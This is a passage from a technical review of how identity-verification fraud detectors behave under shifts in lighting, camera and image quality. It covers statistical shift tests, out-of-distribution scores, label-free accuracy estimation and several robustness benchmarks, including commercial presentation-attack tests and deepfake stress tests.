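Two random halves of one collection differ slightly, so a measured distance must be compared with what chance produces. For MMD, the usual method is a permutation test. The bank mixes all the images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD again. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 1%. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that this procedure keeps the rate of false alarms at exactly the chosen level. For the trained classifier, counting errors is enough. Guessing would give about 500 errors in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 16, so chance can't explain a result of only 150 errors.

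A simpler test uses the detector's own scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

Z = max |F_source(s) − F_target(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If the model has several outputs, the bank can test each one and divide the significance level by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these options on small pictures of digits and everyday objects, which they altered with noise, rotations and other changes. KS tests on the classifier's outputs did best overall. They detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The classifier trained to tell source from target detected 1%, 21%, 51% and 67% from the same numbers of images. When only a tenth of the images had changed, the KS tests detected 25% of the shifts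 from 100 images and 66% from 10,000. A shift would be similarly hard to detect if it came from a new phone that one customer in ten uses.

A small p-value is evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't show that the difference matters, because a test's ability to detect a change depends partly on sample size. According to *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), an MMD test with a suitable kernel will detect any difference given enough samples. Suppose honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a BPCER of 1.0%. If a new phone adds 0.25 to every score, BPCER nearly doubles to 1.9%, but a KS test with 100 images from each phone will usually miss the change. If the phone adds only 0.05, BPCER rises to 1.1%, and a test with 100,000 images from each phone will almost certainly detect it.

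Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A bank that tests once a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm in 30 days, even if the images don't change. It could lower the level to 0.17% (5% ÷ 30), but each test would be less sensitive, and the bank would have to fix the number of tests in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test for data that keep arriving. The test limits the chance of a false alarm and looks for an excessive rise in the model's average error rather than any change in the inputs.

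*USAD* (2026) proposes to test whether the difference exceeds a tolerated size, not whether it is exactly zero. On an object classifier, its two tests flagged fewer than 10% of batches from a harmless variant of the test set and every batch of images altered to fool the classifier. A fraud team would still have to decide how much difference to tolerate, which requires knowing how the difference affects errors.

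### Scores for single images

A test on a whole set cannot tell a bank which customer's picture to check by hand. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores rate one image at a time. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability. A two-class detector computes two numbers, called logits, f_a for attack and f_b for bona fide, and converts them into probabilities:

p(attack) = exp(f_a) / [exp(f_a) + exp(f_b)]

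The score is the larger of the two probabilities, and a low score marks the image as doubtful. With two classes, it measures only how far the probability is from 50%. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) notes that entropy and margin, two other common measures of uncertainty, are equivalent to it in this case. An image of an entirely new kind can still score 99%.

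The energy score keeps some information that the probabilities lose. In the form that *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses, it is

E(x) = −log[exp(f_a) + exp(f_b)]

and a higher value marks a less familiar image. Logits of 5 and 1 give the same probability as logits of 2 and −2, namely 98%, because both pairs differ by 4. But the energies are −5.0 and −2.0, so the second image counts as less familiar.

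The Mahalanobis distance works on the features h. Developers calculate the mean μ_c of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ for both classes. The score of a new image is its distance to the nearer mean:

M(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little. With one feature, a deviation of 2 scores 16 if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.25 if it is 4. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the closest training image, or to the k-th closest. It does not require each class to form a single cloud around its mean, but the company has to store the features of its training images.

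To set a cut-off, developers calculate the score M for source images held back from training and choose a quantile. If they flag everything above the 95th percentile, they flag 5% of familiar images, or 500 of every 10,000 selfies, even when nothing has changed. This sets only the false-alarm rate, so developers need an experiment to find out how many images the cut-off catches after a real change of light or camera.

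*Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing* (2024) tested confidence cut-offs for presentation attack detectors on four datasets not used in training. Removing the images with the lowest confidence scores improved two existing models on two of the datasets. A model with a confidence score based on the Mahalanobis distance improved on all four. These gains apply only to the images that remain. Somebody still has to decide about the removed ones, which may include many images from honest customers with a new phone.

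Confidence also becomes a worse guide to errors when the data change. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* reports the probability that AASIST, a detector of fake speech, is less confident about a recording it classifies wrongly than about one it classifies correctly. This probability was 0.94 on a 2019 benchmark and 0.81 on a shifted benchmark from 2021.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

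If a detector's probabilities were right on average, a bank could estimate its accuracy as the mean of the maximum softmax probability. Networks are often overconfident, so Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Let c(x) be the model's confidence in its answer. ATC chooses a cut-off t on labelled source images so that

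share of source images with c(x) < t = source error

and then estimates

target error = share of target images with c(x) < t

Suppose the detector is wrong on 40 of 2,000 labelled source images. The bank sets t so that 40 of the 2,000 images score below it, though not necessarily the 40 that the detector got wrong. If 700 of 10,000 selfies from the new phone score below t, the estimated error on those selfies is 7%.

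On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photos, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the photos came from a different collection process, compared with 6.0 points for the mean confidence. On digitally altered photos, the errors were 4.9 and 8.5 points. When the target data contained subgroups that were absent from training, ATC's average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the benchmark, and none of these benchmarks contains fraud.

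Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose half of the training images are attacks and the detector has a BPCER of 10% and an APCER of 30%, so it flags 40% of them. In the new setting it flags only 16%. The bank sees the same unlabelled data whether the cause is label shift or covariate shift, but the error rate differs. Under label shift, attacks have fallen to 10% of submissions, and the error is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%. Under covariate shift, 12.5% of flagged images are honest and 25% of accepted images are attacks, as in training, so the error is 0.16 × 12.5% + 0.84 × 25% = 23%.

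These estimates are even less useful when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 submissions are attacks and the detector misses 60 of them instead of 10, the overall error rises by half a percentage point, which is less than the average error of ATC's estimates in its best result. If a new camera lowers every score, the detector misses more attacks, but ATC's estimate of the overall error falls because the honest scores move further from the threshold.

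*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that confidence-based methods do poorly on unbalanced data, and corrects the confidence separately for each class. For fraud, this correction would be based on old attacks and might not suit new ones. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the share of each class in the training data as a reference, which made its estimates less sensitive than mean confidence to changes in the predicted shares. A fraud detector trained on data containing 50% attacks would need a different reference, because the share of attacks in deployment might be 1%.

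A shift can also make confidence a misleading guide to accuracy. In the earlier example, honest customers' scores have mean 0 and the threshold is 2.33. Suppose confidence is measured as the distance from the threshold. If a new phone adds 4.66 to every score, the honest scores are as far above the threshold as they used to be below it. ATC's estimate for honest customers stays the same, while BPCER goes from 1% to 99%. The bank would notice so large a shift from the number of alarms, but only because it already knows that most customers are honest.

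Detectors of fake faces do become confidently wrong in practice. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) corrected the Xception detector's probabilities using familiar kinds of fake, then applied the same correction to fakes from 21 generators. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 3 percentage points for generators where the detector's AUC was above 0.85, and 45 points where it was below 0.60.

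### Whether a larger distance means more errors

A larger d_A does not always mean more detector errors. If a bank's new app prints the date in the corner of every selfie, and the detector's crop removes that corner, a classifier trained on the whole pictures separates old from new perfectly. d_A is then 2, its maximum, but the detector's scores do not change. If instead 2% of honest customers buy a phone whose selfies the detector always flags, BPCER rises from 1% to about 3%. But d_A is only 0.04, because the other 98% of target images look like source images, and even a classifier that recognises the phone perfectly is wrong on 49% of a balanced test set.

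Similar cases occur in real data. Rabanser and colleagues used photos of objects taken from all sides, with half of the viewing angles as the source and the other half as the target. Their tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, reports four datasets on which MMD, energy, softmax, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors all responded strongly, although accuracy did not drop materially. Accuracy falls only if the kinds of input that the model gets wrong become more common, and in these datasets most of the change was among inputs that it classified correctly. Tests can also miss changes designed to cause errors. When Rabanser and colleagues made tiny pixel changes of this kind, an MMD test detected them in only 40% of trials with 1,000 images, though it always detected heavy random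 noise.

The most direct evidence from fraud detection comes from Biswas, who measured how well three detectors recognised fakes from 20 generators. For each generator, he also calculated several quantities that need no labels. Two of them are distances between the new scores and a reference set of familiar ones: the KS statistic, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The third is entropy, which is high when the detector is unsure. The correlations with AUC were:

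| | Xception | EfficientNet-B4 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS distance | +0.96 | −0.34 | −0.94 |
| Wasserstein distance | +0.90 | −0.09 | −0.97 |
| Entropy | −0.84 | −0.38 | −0.95 |

A larger distance went with worse detection for CLIP, where the first two rows are strongly negative, but with better detection for Xception. An alarm level tuned on one of these detectors would pick out the wrong generators on the other. CLIP had a different reference set, which makes it harder to compare with Xception, but the results also differed between Xception and EfficientNet-B4, which shared a reference set.

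The relation with entropy had the expected sign for all three detectors, though it was weak for EfficientNet-B4. Biswas recommends entropy for monitoring, but about 83% of the images in his tests were fakes. At a bank where 1% of submissions are attacks, average entropy would depend almost entirely on honest customers' images, and the tests do not show whether it would still track how well a detector catches attacks.

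In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a reason why plain distance is a poor guide. They trained simple classifiers on the features of general-purpose models and calculated the Fréchet distance from each generator's fakes to the real training images, d_real, and to the nearest group of training fakes, d_fake. The difference d_real − d_fake predicted detection most consistently, with correlations of up to 0.74 for video, 0.63 for faces and 0.70 for speech. These are the highest correlations among many network layers, so they overstate how well the measure predicts detection. In the layer where the face classifier worked best, the correlation was only 0.38.

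For faces, d_real alone correlated positively with AUC, at up to 0.58, so fakes closer to the real training images were harder to detect. By the same logic, a new phone should cause false alarms if it shifts honest selfies closer to the training attacks, while a larger shift in another direction might do no harm. Pagon and colleagues did not test this, since they varied the generators and not the cameras.

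Both studies therefore concern attack shift. There are few published correlations between a distance and the errors caused by a new camera or light. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (Grote, Tapia and Rathgeb, 2026) comes closer. It applies capture-quality measures designed for face images to four sets of identity card images, compares them with the performance of three presentation attack detectors, and concludes that some of the measures could significantly improve detection. But these measures rate the quality of single pictures, not the distance between two capture settings.

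A distance calculated from the images alone also can't be used to predict differences between detectors trained on the same data, because it is the same for all of them. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of one network with different random seeds, using the same training and test images for each, and the copies' accuracy on altered photos still varied widely.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the source-or-target classifier to choose which images to label. A person labels the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new setting, and the company compares the detector's answers with those labels. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. For a bank, nearly all the selected images would come from honest customers, so the check could reveal a rise in BPCER but not in APCER. The selected images are also the most unusual, so the detector's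 error rate on them may be higher than its error rate across all customers with the new phone.

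## Experiments that change the light, the camera or the capture procedure

A controlled experiment can directly measure how many more customers will fail a bank's check in a dark room, which the distance between two sets of images does not show. The experimenters change one condition, keep the detector and as much else as possible the same, and count the errors under both conditions.

### Nine commercial systems in three scenarios

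Howard and colleagues ran such an experiment in September 2024 with 634 paid volunteers and nine presentation attack detectors, each from a different vendor. All nine are passive, meaning they judge a finished picture without asking the user to blink or turn her head. Customers were already using eight of them in live services. Before the test, each vendor set its system to a target BPCER of 1%.

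The volunteers took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. In the office-light scenario, they used an enclosure lit to 600–650 lux. A member of staff guided them, checked each picture and asked for another if necessary. The low-light scenario was the same except that the light was reduced to 0–20 lux. In the automatic-capture scenario, the light was again 600–650 lux, but the volunteers followed instructions on the screen, and an app checked the position and size of the face and took the picture. Everyone took part in automatic capture, and about half also took part in the other two scenarios.

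The study compared each system's highest BPCER on any of the three phones with a limit of 3%. The limit comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which sponsored the study and whose earlier test of such systems had used only well-lit, supervised pictures. The highest BPCERs were:

| System | Office light | Low light | Automatic capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| B | 44% | 31% | 24% |
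| C | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| E | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| F | 5% | 50% | 39% |
| G | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| H | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| I | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Systems below 3% | 7 of 9 (78%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

The effect of low light depended heavily on the phone. In low light, system C flagged 66% of honest selfies from the iPhone, 38% from the Pixel and 4% from the Galaxy, but it flagged almost none from any phone in office light. System D performed worst on the Galaxy and system I on the Pixel, so a bank could not solve the problem by excluding one phone. System B did better on the Galaxy in low light, flagging 16% of honest selfies compared with 44% in office light.

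A few very poor results raised the means. Across all systems and phones, the mean BPCER was 4% in office light, 14% in low light and 8% in automatic capture, while the medians were 0%, 4% and 2%.

Chance could affect whether a system close to the 3% limit passes, but it cannot explain a result like system C's 66%. About 317 volunteers used each phone in low light, so 3% corresponds to nine or ten people. If system G's true BPCER on the Galaxy is 2%, it would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 3% in a repeat of the test, and then no system would have passed in low light.

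### The mixed model and its odds ratios

To estimate the effect of each scenario across all systems, Howard and colleagues fitted a mixed model. For system j, phone k and scenario s, it describes the probability p of an error as

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + v_j + u_jk + β_s

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of an error. The constant β₀ describes a typical system in office light, v_j is one system's deviation from it, and u_jk is that system's further deviation on one phone. The term β_s is the effect of the scenario, with office light set to zero. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed effect for each scenario but treats v_j and u_jk as random draws from normal distributions. These random terms let the model account for the tendency of errors by the same system on the same phone to occur together.

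The estimate of β₀ was −4.27, which corresponds to a BPCER of 1.4%. Low light adds 1.40, giving −2.87 and a BPCER of 5.4%. Automatic capture on its own adds 0.70, giving a BPCER of 2.8%. Because the coefficients are in log-odds, adding 1.40 multiplies the odds by e^1.40, about 4.1, and adding 0.70 multiplies them by about 2.0.

An odds ratio of 4.1 does not mean that the error rate becomes 4.1 times as high. The two ratios are close only when errors are rare:

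| BPCER in office light | Odds | Odds × 4.1 | BPCER in low light | Ratio of the BPCERs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.014 | 0.057 | 5.4% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 44% | 0.79 | 3.2 | 76% | 1.7 |

In the model, vendors' systems one standard deviation better or worse than the typical one have BPCERs of 0.3% and 6.3% in office light. The corresponding figures for phones are 0.5% and 3.9%, so the choice of phone matters almost as much as the choice of vendor.

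But the equation gives low light the same effect on every system and phone. According to the last row of the table, system B should have flagged about 76% of the Galaxy selfies in low light, but it flagged 16%. The fourfold increase in the odds is therefore an average over very different responses, and a bank cannot use it to predict how its own system will behave. The model also has no term for the individual volunteer, although all nine systems judged the same faces. If some faces are hard for several systems, the results are less independent than the model requires, and its p-values (below 0.001 for both scenarios) are too small.

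### Missing attacks and combined changes

Howard and colleagues presented no attacks, so their test did not measure how APCER changes in low light. In the dark, System G might accept honest users because it recognises them well or because it accepts almost anything.

The missing APCER also matters when a bank decides how to respond. Howard and colleagues warn that owners may relax a fragile system to let honest users through, which would weaken it in good light too. If low light raises honest users' scores by one standard deviation, as the new camera did in the earlier example, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33 brings BPCER in low light back to 1% but increases APCER in office light from 5% to 25%.

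The comparison of office light with low light isolates the effect of lighting fairly well, since the enclosure and the staff guidance stayed the same. But the phones use longer exposure and stronger noise removal in the dark, so the measured effect includes the effect of this processing. The test also used only two light levels, so it does not show whether errors begin to rise at 300 lux or at 30.

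Automatic capture changed several things at once. The volunteers worked without guidance, and no staff rejected poor pictures. Apple's and Google's software cropped the faces differently. The light came more from the front and was yellowish (3,200–3,350 K) instead of bluish (6,100–6,250 K). System D's BPCER on the Galaxy rose from 0% to 21%, and any of these changes could have caused this. To separate them, the experimenters could run the app under the office lamps and then ask staff to guide volunteers under the yellowish ones.

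### The OULU-NPU protocols

By 2017, academic researchers had begun to test light, camera and attack device separately. The University of Oulu's *OULU-NPU* is a collection of 4,950 videos of 55 people, filmed with the front cameras of six phones. Each person appears in three sessions with different light and backgrounds. For every person, phone and session, there is one genuine video and four attack videos, one for each of two printers and two displays.

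Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues (2017), in *A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios*, describe a contest in which 13 teams tested detectors on this collection. It used four protocols, each of which keeps something out of training:

| Protocol | Training videos | Test videos | Genuine / attack videos in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
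| I | Sessions 1 and 2 | Session 3 | 120 / 480 |
| II | Printer 1 and display 1 | Printer 2 and display 2 | 360 / 720 |
| III | Five phones | The sixth phone | 60 / 240 |
| IV | All three restrictions | New session, phone and attack devices | 20 / 40 |

Protocols I and III test robustness to capture shift. Protocol II tests robustness to a mild attack shift, since it uses a new printer and display but the same types of attack, prints and replayed videos. In protocols III and IV, the organisers hold out each of the six phones in turn and average the results.

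The scoring rule suits the purpose well because it counts the errors that result when a new phone shifts all the scores, which AUC would not reflect. The organisers set the threshold where the two error rates are equal on separate development videos, which come from the training conditions, and then keep it for the test. The final figure is the average of BPCER and the highest APCER for any attack type.

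Even so, the protocols do not isolate single factors completely. In protocol I, the background changes together with the light, so a detector that has learned to recognise the room may fail because of the new background rather than the new light. The people in the test are also new, and some errors would occur with new people even under the old light. The collection includes videos of the same people from sessions 1 and 2, which could be used to measure those errors, but protocol I does not use them.

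Protocol III requires a newly trained model for each phone. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained by the same procedure can behave differently on an unfamiliar camera, so a poor result may partly reflect one unlucky training run. In protocol IV, each misclassified genuine video raises the BPCER for that phone by 5 percentage points. The contest also let teams train on outside data, which could include lighting or phones similar to those in the test.

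Researchers still use these tests. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) follows all four protocols, and *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026) uses the collection. But all six phones date from 2017 or earlier, so a good score is little evidence that a detector can handle the night modes and multi-exposure processing of newer phones.

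### Recaptured documents in poor light

There is less evidence for documents. In *Multi-Modal Document Presentation Attack Detection with Forensics Trace Disentanglement*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on 48 genuine and 384 recaptured pictures of student cards, taken in normal light. They tested the detectors on a new set of 2,280 genuine and 1,458 recaptured pictures. Some of these show glare and shadows from a direct lamp, some were taken in a dark room with a weak lamp, and others were taken in normal light.

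ViT, a standard image network, had an EER of 23.2% on the new set, and BeiT, a related network, had 14.9%. Chen and colleagues also built a second version of each that receives the traces of blur and halftone as separate inputs, which reduced the EER to 16.6% for ViT and 12.5% for BeiT.

These figures do not measure the effect of poor light alone, because the new set also contains additional card designs and Chen and colleagues used other phones and another printer. They report one result for the whole set, without separating the dark pictures from the normal ones. Poor light may not have been the main difficulty, since ViT did about equally badly (23.1%) and BeiT did worse (22.8%) on a collection of 162 other document types that was not designed around poor light.

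A cleaner experiment would use the same cards and the same phones under each lamp, and would report BPCER and APCER instead of EER for each lamp, at a fixed threshold.

### ImageNet-ES

The largest controlled experiment of this kind uses pictures of general objects. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) showed 2,000 pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a room with no outside light and photographed the screen about 202,000 times. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's ISO (how strongly it amplifies the signal, and with it the noise), shutter speed (how long light reaches the sensor) and aperture (how wide the lens opens).

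For the 1,000 test pictures, they combined three values of each setting, which gives 27 combinations under each lighting condition. They also took five shots with automatic exposure, in which the camera chooses the settings. Because every picture appears under every combination, a difference in accuracy between two settings cannot come from easier pictures. Accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of the 27 combinations | Best combination |
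|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The last column is an upper limit that users couldn't reach in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answers. Still, it shows that most of the lost accuracy depended on the exposure. With automatic exposure, OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g lost much less accuracy than the other two models, which are far smaller and learned from less data.

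The effect of changing the light also depended on the camera settings. For the four models in this comparison, switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points with automatic exposure, but by as much as 18.2 points with some fixed settings. An experiment that varies the light with only one camera setting could therefore show a large effect or almost none.

Baek, Park and colleagues also tested whether five OOD scores accept the images that a classifier gets right and reject those it gets wrong. The maximum softmax probability separated the two groups fairly well. ViM, a newer score, often rated images as familiar under settings where accuracy was close to zero, although it did best on images of unfamiliar objects. If a bank chooses an OOD score because it detects unrelated content, such as a picture of a dog in place of a selfie, the score may still fail to flag badly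 exposed selfies.

The team also fine-tuned ResNet-50 with some of the real captures, which raised its accuracy on the test captures from 49.6% to 55.8%. Adding strong digital alterations to milder ones lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 49.1%. The training and test captures came from the same room, so the gain may be smaller with another camera or other lamps.

ImageNet-ES cannot supply bona fide images for testing a recapture detector, because every image in it is a photo of a screen and the detector should flag them all. Baek, Park and colleagues themselves note that a screen emits its own light and does not reflect lamplight as a solid object would.

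### Camera settings chosen for the model

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, the same research group (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaced the glowing screen with objects that emit no light and photographed them under six lighting conditions, with the same 27 combinations of settings. Averaged over twelve models, accuracy was 34.2% with automatic exposure and 21.4% with a randomly chosen combination. On the earlier screen photos, automatic exposure did worse than a random choice, at 59.8% against 65.6%. Automatic exposure thus did poorly in the first experiment partly because the camera was photographing a bright screen.

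The same researchers also proposed Lens, a method that photographs a scene with several settings and keeps the picture the model is most confident about. It raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 85.6% on the screen photos and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the new photos. But the best single combination of settings for all scenes reached 58.3% on the new photos, so choosing settings for each scene added little. That combination was chosen using the test results, which inflates its score.

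Taking all 27 pictures required 2.41 seconds. When the researchers used only 18 combinations with fast shutter speeds, the time fell to 0.16 seconds. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy then did not drop on the screen photos, but on the new ones it fell from 39.6% to 31.4%. The chosen pictures often looked too dark or too bright to people, so customers or staff who judge pictures by eye may reject the ones that suit the model.

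Baek, Han and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be confident and wrong. In *Measurement Plasticity*, a later paper from the group, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore select the pictures whose features are closest in mean and variance to those of ordinary training images, and take a vote among the model's predictions for several of them. With a version of CLIP, this reached 87.9% on the screen photos and 67.3% on the new ones. The best result when selecting by confidence was 84.9% and 65.2%.

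None of these experiments involved fraud, where keeping the picture with the most confident prediction carries an additional risk. Suppose an attacker holds up a print, the app photographs it with three settings, and the detector gives attack probabilities of 70%, 60% and 2%. The third is low because that exposure hides the halftone dots. It is also the most confident prediction, with a 98% probability that the picture is bona fide, so the app keeps that picture and the attack succeeds. If the app instead kept the picture with the highest attack probability, it would catch the print but reject more honest customers. With five pictures, a BPCER of 1% for each and independent errors, 4.9% of honest customers would fail the check.

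## Stress tests with digitally altered images

Photographing hundreds of volunteers under several lamps is expensive, but software can imitate some of the same changes in seconds. In a digital stress test, a company takes labelled test images and blurs, darkens, recolours, shrinks or recompresses them, or adds noise, at several strengths. It then runs its detector on every copy at the live system's threshold and records BPCER and APCER for each alteration and strength.

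Each altered image can be compared with its original, so the company can count the decisions that change. Suppose the detector flags 10 of 1,000 honest selfies before recompression and 25 afterwards, with 8 flagged both times. Recompression caused 17 new false alarms and removed 2. If it had no systematic effect, each of the 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 (the p-value) would be 0.07%. The same totals from two separate groups of 1,000 customers would give a p-value of about 1%.

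A stress test also has to check the decision threshold used in live operation. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 difficult images and found that some with a high AUC made poor decisions at their default thresholds.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The usual model for such tests comes from object recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet photos in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog, brightness and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The resulting collection, ImageNet-C, therefore has 75 versions of every test photo. To allow for the fact that some alterations are harder than others, they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image network. If E(s, c) is the error rate at strength s of alteration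 c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model / the same sum for AlexNet

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 alterations. A second measure, the relative corruption error (relative CE), first subtracts each model's error on unaltered photos. Suppose AlexNet is wrong on 40% of unaltered photos and 80% of blurred ones, while a newer model is wrong on 20% and 70%. The newer model's CE is 70/80 = 88%, but its relative CE is (70 − 20)/(80 − 40) = 125%. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but blur raises its error rate more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on unaltered photos, but its mCE was only 23% lower.

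Developers are discouraged from training on the alterations used in a stress test, because the test is meant to measure how a model handles unfamiliar ones. *Distilled Transformers with Locally Enhanced Global Representations for Face Forgery Detection* (2024) applies this principle to a detector of fake faces. The detector's training had already included Gaussian noise, so its developers tested it with uniform noise instead.

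Mean corruption error (mCE) is too coarse a measure for a fraud detector. It combines missed fraud and false alarms into one number, and it gives fog the same weight as JPEG compression, although fog rarely affects customers' passport photos.

### Results for morphs and generated images

Tests of this kind have existed for fake faces for several years. *Impact of Benign Modifications on Discriminative Performance of Deepfake Detectors* (2021) already used JPEG compression, resizing and changes of brightness. Comparable tests on recaptured documents and receipts are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns passport portraits. A face morph blends the portraits of two people into one picture, so that both may be able to use the same passport. *R-FLoRA* (2026) tests a morph detector on blurred pictures without retraining it, where σ is the width of the blur:

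| Blur | EER | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.8–5.2% |
| σ = 1 | 8.7% | 7.3–10.2% |
| σ = 2 | 22.7% | 19.9–25.5% |
| σ = 3 | 27.3% | 23.1–31.4% |

Mild blur more than doubled the EER compared with unaltered pictures, and the two intervals do not overlap, although the paper describes performance in the two conditions as close. The paper also reports that the detector coped better with added noise. Because these figures are EERs, they do not show whether a system with a fixed threshold would reject more genuine portraits, accept more morphs, or both.

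*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of generated-image detectors. The organisers altered half of the test images, applying one to five alterations in sequence to each, from a set of 36 types. They treated real and generated images in the same way. The winning team's AUC was 0.997 on unaltered images and 0.972 on altered ones. Among the nine leading teams, Shallow Real had the third-highest AUC on unaltered images, 0.995, but the lowest on altered ones, 0.834.

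The fall in AUC from 0.997 to 0.972 could mean many more missed fakes. If the scores of both classes followed normal distributions with the same spread, and the system wrongly flagged 1% of real images, the winner would miss 5% of unaltered fakes and 35% of altered ones. For Shallow Real, the figures would be 9% and 83%. These estimates make the favourable assumption that the threshold is reset for the altered images. The published results combine all the alterations in one AUC, so they do not show which is most harmful. Some of the 36 types, such as attacks that erase watermarks, have little relevance to photos from an honest customer's phone.

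Neural compression may be a particular problem for honest users. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) predicts that JPEG AI, a standard that compresses and rebuilds pictures with neural networks, will push the scores of genuine images towards fake, causing more false alarms. It adds that the scores of synthetic images can also change.

### The Sumsub benchmark

Fraudsters can also degrade a fake on purpose to get it past a detector, a risk that *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) points out. Two employees of Sumsub, an identity-verification company, tested this on face swaps. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 swapped faces from three public photo collections, using the generators SimSwap and Inswapper. They then produced versions that were at most 128 pixels in size, versions with JPEG compression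 at quality 75, and versions "enhanced" by GPEN, a neural network that restores poor photos of faces. Averaged over the two generators, the AUCs of six open-source detectors were:

| Detector | Original | 128 pixels | JPEG 75 | GPEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| M2TR | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| RECCE | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| CADDM | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
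| MAT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| SBI | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Three of the six detectors in this benchmark, FF, M2TR and RECCE, were already close to guessing (an AUC of 0.5) before anyone altered the images. Of the other three, SBI collapsed when the fakes were small, CADDM declined moderately under every alteration, and MAT improved under two of the three alterations. These results support a weaker claim than the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), which says that simple changes in image quality defeat most open-source detectors.

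MAT's improvement probably comes from the test design. As Pirogov and Artemev describe it, they altered only the fakes. A detector can then treat compression as a sign of a fake, and they note that FF and MAT seem to do this. On one of the photo collections, MAT's AUC after JPEG compression was a perfect 1.00. In a bank's system, genuine selfies are compressed too, so MAT would lose this advantage and might raise false alarms. The test cannot measure such false alarms because the real photos are never altered.

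The averages also hide large differences between the photo collections. On small SimSwap fakes, MAT's overall AUC was 0.83, but it was 0.91 for faces from the FairFace collection and 0.35 for faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild. A detector with a good AUC could still be useless at its default threshold. MAT had an AUC of 0.90 on unaltered SimSwap fakes from FairFace, but its accuracy at that threshold was 50.3%, almost exactly what it would get by calling every picture fake.

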